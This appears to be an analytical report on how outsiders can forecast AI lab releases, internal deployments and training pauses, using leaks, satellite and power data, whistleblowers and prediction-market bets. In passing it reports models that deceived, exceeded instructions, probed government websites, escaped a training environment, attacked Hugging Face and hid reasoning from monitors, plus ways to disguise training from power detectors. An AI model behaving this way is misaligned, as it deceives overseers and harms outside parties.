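Forecasts of launch dates improve in the last few weeks before a launch, partly because a lab can't prepare a product for millions of people without leaving traces. Developers find the new model's name in an app, or try the model on a testing site without knowing whose it is. Labs control most of these traces and know that outsiders look for them, so the value of each trace as evidence depends partly on how hard it would be for the lab to hide or fake.

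### Unnamed models on comparison sites

On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Willison (2024) quotes the operators' policy of letting companies test unreleased models there without naming them. The company learns how people rate its model, and outsiders can try it before any release.

In late April 2024, users found a strong model of unknown origin on the site under the name "gpt2-chatbot". OpenAI launched GPT-4o about two weeks later. Manifold's later play-money market on GPT-5, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, mentions these "GPT2 chatbots" in its rules as a test that would not have counted as a release.

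Lead times vary widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested prototypes on Arena months before its R1 model became famous in the West, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. In October 2026, there was about a day's warning of Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. 字母榜's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026) ("Kimi K3.1 can't hide any more") reports that a model called Kibitz appeared on 22 October and users suspected it was the next Kimi model. The next morning, Kimi's official account posted a video with "Kimi K3.1" visible on a computer screen.

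Users can often work out who made an unnamed model from its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into the pieces a model reads. Each family of models cuts text differently, so the number of pieces in a given prompt helps identify the family. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The researcher Ben Davis sent it 25 prompts. 李 reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* ("Mystery AI model points to Zhipu") that the piece counts matched those of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, apart from a constant difference of 75. Ox Alpha also processed video the same way as another Zhipu model. Davis was "99% certain" that it was Zhipu's, though the company had not confirmed this. Such a match is better evidence of a model's family than of its owner, because a company that builds on another's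 published model will probably keep that model's tokenizer.

Three earlier unnamed models on OpenRouter in 2026 turned out to be early versions of named products, according to 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) ("Big-name AI companies turn to anonymous testing"), but these are only the models that somebody claimed. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, without stating how many of the tests led to a launch. A lab can test several versions and discard most of them, so one unnamed model is only modest evidence that a launch is near.

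The tested version can also differ from the released one. In April 2025 Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A lab can hide this trace and lose only feedback. Many labs want the attention, since developers will try a mysterious free model when they might ignore one from a company they barely know. Labs may also want the data. Ox Alpha's unnamed provider, for example, kept every prompt (Constantin, 2026, *A free AI model is winning over developers*). A lab that wants to keep a model secret won't upload it, so the absence of a mystery model is almost no evidence about what a lab has.

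### Names in code and error messages

Before a launch, engineers have to connect the new model to the lab's apps, and some of that work happens in public. In late February 2026, an OpenAI engineer mentioned GPT-5.4 in a proposed change to the public code of Codex, the company's programming tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a second mention by 2 March. *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* (Noles, 2026) describes an error message that a journalist got from Codex that evening, which contained a long model name beginning with "gpt-5.4". OpenAI launched the model on 5 March, six days after the first mention.

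GPT-5.5 appeared in Codex logs 10 to 14 days before its launch on 23 April, according to AIxploria's *GPT-5.6 Spotted in Codex Logs* (2026). PiunikaWeb reported that some developers could briefly select it and run real tasks the day before launch. GPT-5.6 appeared in the logs on 14 May, three weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Developers were still waiting for it on 3 June, so the logs gave at least 20 days' warning. In *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness*, Vaughan (2026) suggested a mid-June launch, based on the 49 days between the previous two launches.

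Some of these traces are stronger evidence than others. Anyone with access to the code can add a model's name to it, as a placeholder or to start a rumour. An error message from the company's servers is harder to explain unless the model is already running there, and a model that answers questions is very strong evidence that it exists and is nearly ready. A lab could hide all three fairly easily by using codenames and keeping its code private.

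A leaked model name is less reliable than the timing of the leak. On 2 November 2026, 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.5 exposed overnight") reported that someone had found "Claude Mythos 5.5" in the source code of Anthropic's website. A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may have changed the number, or 5.5 may be a different model that it has not released.

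### Partners, safety documents and dates

A lab that plans a restricted release has to tell its partners, and often the government. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Partner access was a good sign of a public launch only because OpenAI had said one was coming. Anthropic's partners, including Apple (MacRumors, 2026), had Mythos Preview for two months before the public got a comparable model, and Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted.

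Restrictions on who can use a model are harder to predict than its launch. The name Claude Mythos leaked 12 days before Anthropic announced that it would restrict access, but a name doesn't indicate who will have access. A published finding that a model has dangerous abilities is more useful. OpenAI's 7 August post about Astra gave outsiders almost four weeks to infer that the company might limit the model's strongest hacking tools to trusted testers, as it did in September.

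System cards and similar documents are detailed but usually come out too late to help forecast a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra came out on launch day. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September, the week they launched. These documents can still reveal an internal model that has no launch date, as Anthropic's August risk report did with Model 2.

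New cloud capacity is also a poor guide to launch dates. Serving a popular model takes many chips, but OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on multi-year contracts. A new contract therefore suggests that a lab expects to grow, not that it will release a particular model soon. A sudden shift of existing chips from research to serving customers would be more informative, but only the lab and its cloud provider would see it.

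A lab can also prepare a launch and then cancel it. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of that month and two more models the week before, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls "breakneck". A forecaster who extrapolated from that pace would have expected GPT-6.1 on schedule. Even a source among OpenAI's partners could have reported the plan accurately and been wrong about the outcome, because the decision depended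 on internal test results.

Slipping dates give some warning that a lab may shelve a product. OpenAI moved its planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT from December 2025 to early 2026, then dropped the date, citing unresolved safety and compliance concerns, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* (2026). But software is often late for ordinary reasons, and outsiders can only see a delay if the lab has announced a date.

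### Before a pause

OpenAI paused training again in September 2026. On Friday 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Counting this pause, OpenAI and Anthropic began pauses or delays in at least four of the 22 months from January to November (11 for each lab), or 18 percent. The earlier estimate, based on three such months, was 14 percent.

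A forecaster who treated disclosed incidents as a sign of a pause would have predicted the one that Friday, but only a few hours ahead and probably for the wrong reason. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI said in its own report that the pause was linked to a separate event on 20 September, when a model escaped a restricted training environment. The public did not know about that escape during the next five days, when knowing about it would have helped predict the pause.

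Labs find it harder to hide an incident when their agents reach someone else's computers, because the other party may notice. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If a model misbehaves entirely within the lab's own systems, outsiders have nothing to find. False alarms are also common, as the summer's incidents at other labs showed.

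The most specific early sign of OpenAI's August pause was a conference talk. In the first week of August, at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. OpenAI did not disclose its two-week RL pause until 18 August, so the audience had at least 11 days' notice that something had changed, though not of what had stopped. Such remarks cost almost nothing to prevent, because a lab can tell its speakers to avoid the subject. (Unauthorised leaks from staff are another matter.)

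Moving engineers and freezing product features would both be useful signs if outsiders saw them in time. Anthropic did both in April 2026, but it also launched Claude Opus 4.7 that month, so an outsider watching its products would have seen no sign of a slowdown. Staff moves are harder to hide than a feature freeze, since hundreds of people may know about them and some will update their job titles online. Even so, Anthropic's staff moves before its November delay gave outsiders no usable warning.

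### When the model stays inside

Internal deployment involves no visible launch preparations, so outsiders have to look for its effects. The clearest sign is a result that no public model could have produced. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya pointed out that the public knew of one OpenAI model only from its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that OpenAI would not release it for months. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 revealed an unreleased Claude model in the same way.

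A forecaster can infer a hidden model from a result only after ruling out public ones. An expert who guides a public model for weeks, with a large computing budget, may get much further than ordinary users. The best test is to give the same problem and similar help to public models, preferably ones trained before the answer was published. If the result is a proof, checking that it is correct doesn't show who or what found it.

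This trace shows that a model existed by a certain date, but not how many staff use it or whether the lab intends to sell it. Hiding the result means giving up publicity that would help a company recruit researchers and raise money. A lab that used its best model only to improve its own training methods would give up much less, because it would have kept those methods private anyway.

Incidents can also reveal internal models. According to MacRumors, OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model" that was not Astra. Outsiders learned of this second unreleased model because it had attacked Hugging Face.

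Rising code output is much weaker evidence. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI wrote about 90 percent of Anthropic's internal code. That share could rise because staff have a better secret model or because they use the public one more. It also can't rise much further, so a big improvement in the model might barely change it. The number of finished changes per engineer has no such upper limit, but outsiders usually have only the figures a lab chooses to publish.

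### Computing power that customers don't explain

In principle, outsiders could estimate a lab's total computing power, subtract what its customers use, and attribute the rest to internal work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals for five labs in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. Its central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

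About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 served customers. If that half was 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, the remainder was between 380,000 and 1.31 million. Outsiders could miss a whole secret training programme within that range of more than 900,000, since Epoch AI estimates that one million is enough for dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

Anthropic's computing capacity is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap, or the memo might be wrong, since a competitor wrote it.

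Better totals would not solve the problem, because the remainder combines experiments, final training runs, safety tests and AI agents working for staff. Only the agents' work is internal deployment in the usual sense. A lab could also hide internal use by reporting it under customer products that its employees use.

### Satellites, power meters and chip sales

Data centres are too large to hide, and Epoch AI finds them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to work out how much power the computers could use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within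 a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

Permits often describe buildings that don't exist yet, dated images show when builders clear land and finish roofs, and heat images from drones help show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This evidence can therefore give a government a year or more of warning about capacity, earlier than any other trace.

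But the method misses a lot. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without visible cooling fans. The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI confused two kinds of cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

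Even a perfect estimate of a site's computing capacity doesn't show who is using it. In its *Google Omaha* entry, Epoch AI estimates the site's chips, power and cost in detail but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Chip sales don't show who uses the chips either. Epoch AI finds that five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

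Satellite images can't show whether a training run has stopped, because a training pause leaves the buildings and their cooling equipment unchanged. They can show a pause in construction, which affects what a lab can train in a year or two. For example, they showed that Microsoft had paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, which suggested a later opening date.

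Electricity use might show whether a lab is training a large model or serving customers. In large training runs, thousands of chips work in step and then wait for each other, so their power use rises and falls together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites swings of "tens of megawatts" while Meta trained one of its Llama models. Serving customers should produce a smoother pattern because it involves many separate requests.

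*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia chip to distinguish training, serving and ordinary computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models the detector had not seen before. The experimenters then disguised training as serving in four ways. For three of these disguises, a detector trained on the others still caught at least 99 percent of the training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) attempted the harder task of detecting training from a meter for a whole data centre, but used simulated power data because it lacked real measurements.

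An operator can also smooth out the swings by adding servers gradually, though this probably loses a little speed. A lab that pauses one run will usually use the chips for something else. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest RL run was on hold in August. A pause in RL may be especially hard to detect because the model spends much of RL generating answers, which resembles serving customers. A power meter would work best on a long pre-training run at a known site, if the utility or the lab shared the readings.

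### The traces ranked

The table ranks the traces for each decision by how much they should change an outsider's forecast. The ranking is a judgement based on few cases. Warning times are the time between the trace appearing and the lab's announcement, except for internal deployment, where the trace appears only after staff have started using the model.

| Decision | Trace, best first | Warning so far | False alarms | Cost of hiding it |
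|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1. Name in server messages, or model briefly usable | 1 day to 3 weeks or more | Few, but the version number may be wrong | Low |
| | 2. Release to partners | Days to 9 weeks | Some: the model may stay restricted | High: partners know |
| | 3. Unnamed model on a comparison site | 1 day to months | Probably many | Almost none |
| | 4. System card | None | Few | Low before launch |
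| Restricted release | 1. Published finding of dangerous ability | About 4 weeks | Some: safeguards may allow a wide release | Low, unless the law requires disclosure |
| | 2. Leaked model name | 12 days | Many: a name doesn't reveal who will get access | Low |
| Internal deployment | 1. Result beyond public models | After use begins, sometimes months before release | Few, if public models have failed at the same task | Lost publicity |
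| | 2. Incident involving an unreleased model | After use begins | Few | High if outsiders are affected |
| | 3. Rising code output | After use begins | Many | Almost none |
| | 4. Unexplained computing power | None yet | Many | Low |
| Training pause | 1. Disclosed incident | Hours to almost 3 weeks | Many | High if outsiders are affected |
| | 2. Staff remarks in public talks | At least 11 days, in one case | Unknown | Low |
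| | 3. Slipped launch date | None yet | Many | Low |
| | 4. Engineers moved or features frozen | None yet | Many | Moderate |
| | 5. Power use | None yet | Unknown outside simulations | Probably low |

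## What insiders reveal through leaks, letters and bets

Evidence visible from outside a lab seldom reveals a training pause in time, but some of the lab's staff know about it from the first day. A source among them can help a forecaster, but even a very good source may not be enough. In 1981 the CIA had such a source in Poland, who described the planning for martial law, and Washington was still unprepared for the decision to impose it.

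### The colonel who told the CIA

Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish General Staff, had been passing secrets to the United States for almost a decade when the independent trade union Solidarity began to challenge Poland's communist government in 1980. He gave the CIA detailed reports on the government's plans for martial law. Yet in mid-November 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, still wrote to President Reagan about a "peaceful revolution" in Poland. Polish troops and security forces suppressed it on the evening of 12 December.

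Douglas MacEachin, who had worked on the CIA's analysis of the crisis, later reviewed the declassified record and concluded in *US Intelligence and the Polish Crisis 1980-1981* (2001) that the agencies had collected enough information. But analysts and officials did not believe that Poland would use its army in massive force against its own citizens unless Soviet troops also intervened. They had held this view since mid-1980 and interpreted each new report in light of it. Washington warned loudly of a Soviet invasion in December 1980 and less loudly the following spring, but gave no warning in the six weeks before the crackdown.

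Kukliński had added to the fear of an invasion. According to History Ireland's *Soviet invasion?*, he told the CIA on 4 December 1980 that fifteen Soviet divisions would enter Poland on the 8th. They didn't, possibly because of the American warnings, so even he had given an apparent false alarm.

A rival explanation is that the CIA guarded Kukliński's reports so closely that the people who needed them never saw them. MacEachin mentions this charge but considers disbelief the main cause. The CIA published his study, so it is not a neutral source on the CIA's secrecy. Nelson claims in a memoir, *US Strategic Early Warning in Poland (1980-1981)*, that the US Army's intelligence staff in Europe warned of martial law more than a year ahead. If so, the warning either did not reach the right officials or did not convince them. Kukliński could not have helped in the last five weeks or so before the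 crackdown, because the CIA had already flown him out of Poland.

Washington's silence may also have influenced the decision. In 1986 a Polish government spokesman said that his government had known about the leak and taken the lack of any American reaction as a "reticent go-ahead". The Los Angeles Times' *Poland Claims CIA Mole Warned U.S. of Plans to Impose Martial Law* reported that the State Department called this self-serving, and it probably was. But if a lab finds out that a regulator learned of its plans from an employee and did nothing, executives can likewise treat the silence as consent.

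### What the Axios report established

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 is the most important leak so far about whether labs will release their strongest models. Neither company denied its central claim. When asked about keeping models internal, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," but did not deny that the company faces that choice. Mills also heard from sources that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, executives have a specific reason to delay a release.

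The most useful detail for a forecaster came from the spokesperson, who mentioned "delays to pre-training for a recent model" to allow for more security. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pre-training delay six days later. If both meant the same delay, the public could have learned of it before his announcement, from half a sentence near the end of an article about something else. But the spokesperson gave no dates, and "a recent model" could mean a different one.

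The anonymous sources were much vaguer. They named no models or dates, and "many employees" could mean fifty people or a thousand. Some sources worked outside the companies. Employees who agree to talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, and several of them may have been describing the same meeting.

They also weren't the decision-makers, and some told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This makes the article hard to use in a forecast. Staff might talk to the press because their company is about to withhold a model, or because it is about to release one against their advice. If such an article is equally likely in both situations, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the forecast.

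Amodei confirmed in his essay of 30 November that withholding was closer to the truth in this case, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic may have decided to hold models back before the article came out. If so, the sources were revealing part of a secret rather than predicting anything.

The sources' motives are unknown, but some claims suit more motives than others. A worried researcher and a proud one would both say that the secret models are astonishingly powerful, and so might Anthropic, whose shares had started trading five days earlier. Claims of a bitter internal dispute are more credible because they embarrass the employer and bring the source no obvious benefit, unless the source wants to influence the outcome.

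### What a thousand signatures are worth

"Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

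Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the letter. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). An employee risks very little by signing a letter that the boss has also signed, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of staff opinion than it appears. The letter was better evidence of what the leaders were willing to say in public.

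Letters against an employer's wishes are rarer and more informative. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time. A protest like this can alert outsiders that executives are close to a decision, even if it doesn't reveal what they will decide.

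OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed training pauses within weeks of "Pacing the Frontier", but the attack on Hugging Face is the likelier cause of OpenAI's pause. By 30 July, Sam Altman had said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Altman's remark also came at least 19 days before OpenAI's own account of its two-week RL pause, and was more specific than the conference talk in early August. But he did not say which training had stopped or for how long. He may have meant only the shutdown of risky work on OpenAI's research computers immediately after the attack.

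### Whom the law protects

An employee who wants to disclose something specific takes a much bigger risk than one who signs a popular letter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are considering speaking up can tell who is right.

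California's SB 53, a 2025 law that imposes reporting duties on frontier AI labs, protects some whistleblowers. Its new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer who prepares launches or runs training clusters probably doesn't qualify, although an older state law still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

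A covered employee can report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, such as the company failing to follow its own safety framework. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Reporters are not on the list, so telling Axios about the same danger would not qualify.

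If the employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. That rule would help in a case like the January dismissal, where motives are in dispute. Large labs must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors every quarter.

None of this gives the public much warning. The law exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The attorney general can pass individual reports to the governor, state agencies or the federal government, so officials could learn of a danger much sooner than the public.

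Federal proposals would go further. The main bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the danger is not catastrophic. It would cover independent contractors and former employees as well as current employees. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but notes that it would protect no one else. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

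Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show how SB 53 and the federal bill differ. An employee who had foreseen the attack and warned a government body might have had no protection, because most American whistleblower laws for private companies cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped, since the attack is not known to have come close to the law's thresholds for injuries or damage. The federal bill's lower threshold would have given the employee a much better case.

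Even the federal bill would not cover everything a forecaster wants to know. A lab that keeps a well-behaved model for its own research and pulls years ahead of everyone else may be breaking no law and creating no specific danger. A lab that pauses training is doing even less wrong. Whistleblower laws are therefore most likely to reveal reckless decisions, and seldom cautious ones.

Campaigners also seem to treat whistleblower protection as a secondary issue. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer and complained that labs had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. But they left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands and listed it among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

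### Betting on the launch date

An employee can also reveal a secret by betting on it. Polymarket hides traders' names, but every bet appears on a public ledger under the wallet (account) that placed it. In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired, reports that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Most were about products, including GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

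In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history staked a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Two days after the board removed Altman in November 2023, another new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again. That trader may have had inside information or just noticed that the staff and Microsoft were on Altman's side.

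The Information found a similar pattern before OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. In the week before the launch, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and four of them together won more than $13,000. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes an account that made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

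### How researchers detect informed trading

A lucky bet and an informed one can look the same, so researchers search for patterns across many bets. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. For each wallet in each market, they combined five signals: whether the bets were large compared with other traders' bets, large compared with the trader's own other bets, profitable, placed shortly before the event, and concentrated on one side. The 210,718 wallet-market pairs they flagged won 69.9 percent of the time and earned an estimated $143 million in abnormal profit.

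The win rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the screen counts profit as one of its five signals and so favours bets that won. Mitts and Ofir report that the rate is still far above what chance would produce. They acknowledge that they can't see what any trader knew, or whether a winning bet was part of a larger strategy that lost money.

A second method, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, tests whether an account is skilled. It keeps the events, amounts and timing of the account's trades, randomizes whether each was a buy or a sell 10,000 times, and checks how often the random versions do as well as the real one. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that 3.14 percent of accounts passed. As many as 5 percent could pass by luck alone, so this is weak evidence of skill. More persuasively, 44 percent of the accounts that passed on one set of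 events passed again on another.

The skill test excludes accounts that traded in fewer than ten events, so it would probably miss an insider who bet on only one. To find such insiders, Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for new accounts that bet heavily on a single event and then went quiet. They flagged 1,950, but nobody has measured how many had inside information. Encouragingly, one flagged account's profit matched, to the dollar, the figure in an indictment of an American soldier. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, and he has pleaded not guilty.

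A third method measures how far a price moved before the news. Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* (2026) defines a leakage score:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents before the announcement and pays out 100, the score is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5, meaning that half of the price movement came before the public knew. The score is hard to use on contracts with a deadline, such as "released by 30 June", because their prices tend to fall as time passes without a release. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applied a version adapted to deadlines to 12,708 markets where insiders might plausibly trade. This version produced a score for only 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news changed slightly.

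The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), a research group, uses a simpler test. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* counts bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, which should win at most 35 percent of the time. These bets won 14 percent of the time across Polymarket and 25 percent of the time in political markets, and neither rate is suspicious by itself because both are below 35 percent. But more than half of such bets on military markets won, according to ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. ACDC also found that wallets with near-perfect records were more common in markets where a group or institution decides the outcome than in elections. Markets on model releases are of the first kind, because the lab decides whether to release.

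### Bets as a warning

These methods work mostly after the event, since analysts need to know the outcome before they can tell who profited. While a market is open, an observer can see large bets from new wallets but can't tell whether the traders know anything. Unusual Whales' cases are bets that looked suspicious, and in the best-known ones the traders won. To use a cluster of large bets from new wallets as a warning, a forecaster would also need to know how often similar clusters on launch dates lose.

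Such bets give little warning, under two days for the browser and at most a week for GPT-5.2. One account placed its first bet on the February 2026 American and Israeli strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news. Sometimes the bets give no useful signal. A week before Claude Opus 4.7 launched, traders still doubted it was coming soon, so any insiders either stayed away or bet too little to move the market.

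Insiders reveal less about pauses than about launches. Fewer people know about a pause, and someone who knows the lab will keep one secret has no reason to buy a contract that pays out only if the pause is announced. That person could instead bet that the next model won't launch by a given date, but the resulting drop in price would look like the normal decline as the deadline approaches.

Outsiders can also fake the signal. Anyone can open new wallets, and $309,486 would be a trivial sum for a company that wanted to mislead a competitor about a launch. Other traders could then amplify the false signal, because ACDC found that fast traders can spot likely insiders on the public ledger and trade on what they see.

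Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* recalls. That incentive is now weaker. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's internal data and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The most serious charges carry up to 20 years in prison. Google told Axios that he had used a tool available to all employees (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026), and Polymarket said it had helped the prosecutors.

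Exchanges have begun to examine small bets too. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kalshi, a regulated American competitor of Polymarket, was examining a handful of such bets. The appointment was one leader's private choice, like a chief executive's decision about a model. Some of the bets may have won by luck, though, since a few long shots will be correct if enough people guess.

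Insiders who bet large sums from new accounts just before an announcement are the most likely to be caught, and their bets are the easiest for outsiders to notice. More careful insiders can bet small amounts from an old account. Mitts and Ofir's screen ignores positions below $500, and a forecaster watching the market would have no reason to treat such a bet as more than a guess.

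## What governments can require and collect

Governments can order companies to report, so they don't have to wait for a leak or a suspicious bet. They have rarely given AI labs such orders. In December 2026, no American law required a frontier lab to tell any government in advance that it would release a model, start using one internally or pause its training. The laws in force mostly require summaries of risk, which can arrive weeks after a decision. In the United States, the earliest notice comes from voluntary testing arrangements.

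### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the lab specifies. It doesn't have to include which models staff are using, how many people have access or when they got it, so a lab could comply by writing that it had assessed the risk and found it low.

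Even a candid summary would often come after the public had heard of the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the public heard of it. If a lab reports every 91 days and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls due in the first 42 days is 46 percent (42 ÷ 91). The chance that one falls due during a two-week training pause is 15 percent, and SB 53 doesn't require labs to report pauses.

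The law gives no warning of launches either. A lab has to publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it, so it can wait until launch day. A restricted release to selected partners counts as deployment, but sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not. A lab could therefore delay the report by describing its first partners as evaluators.

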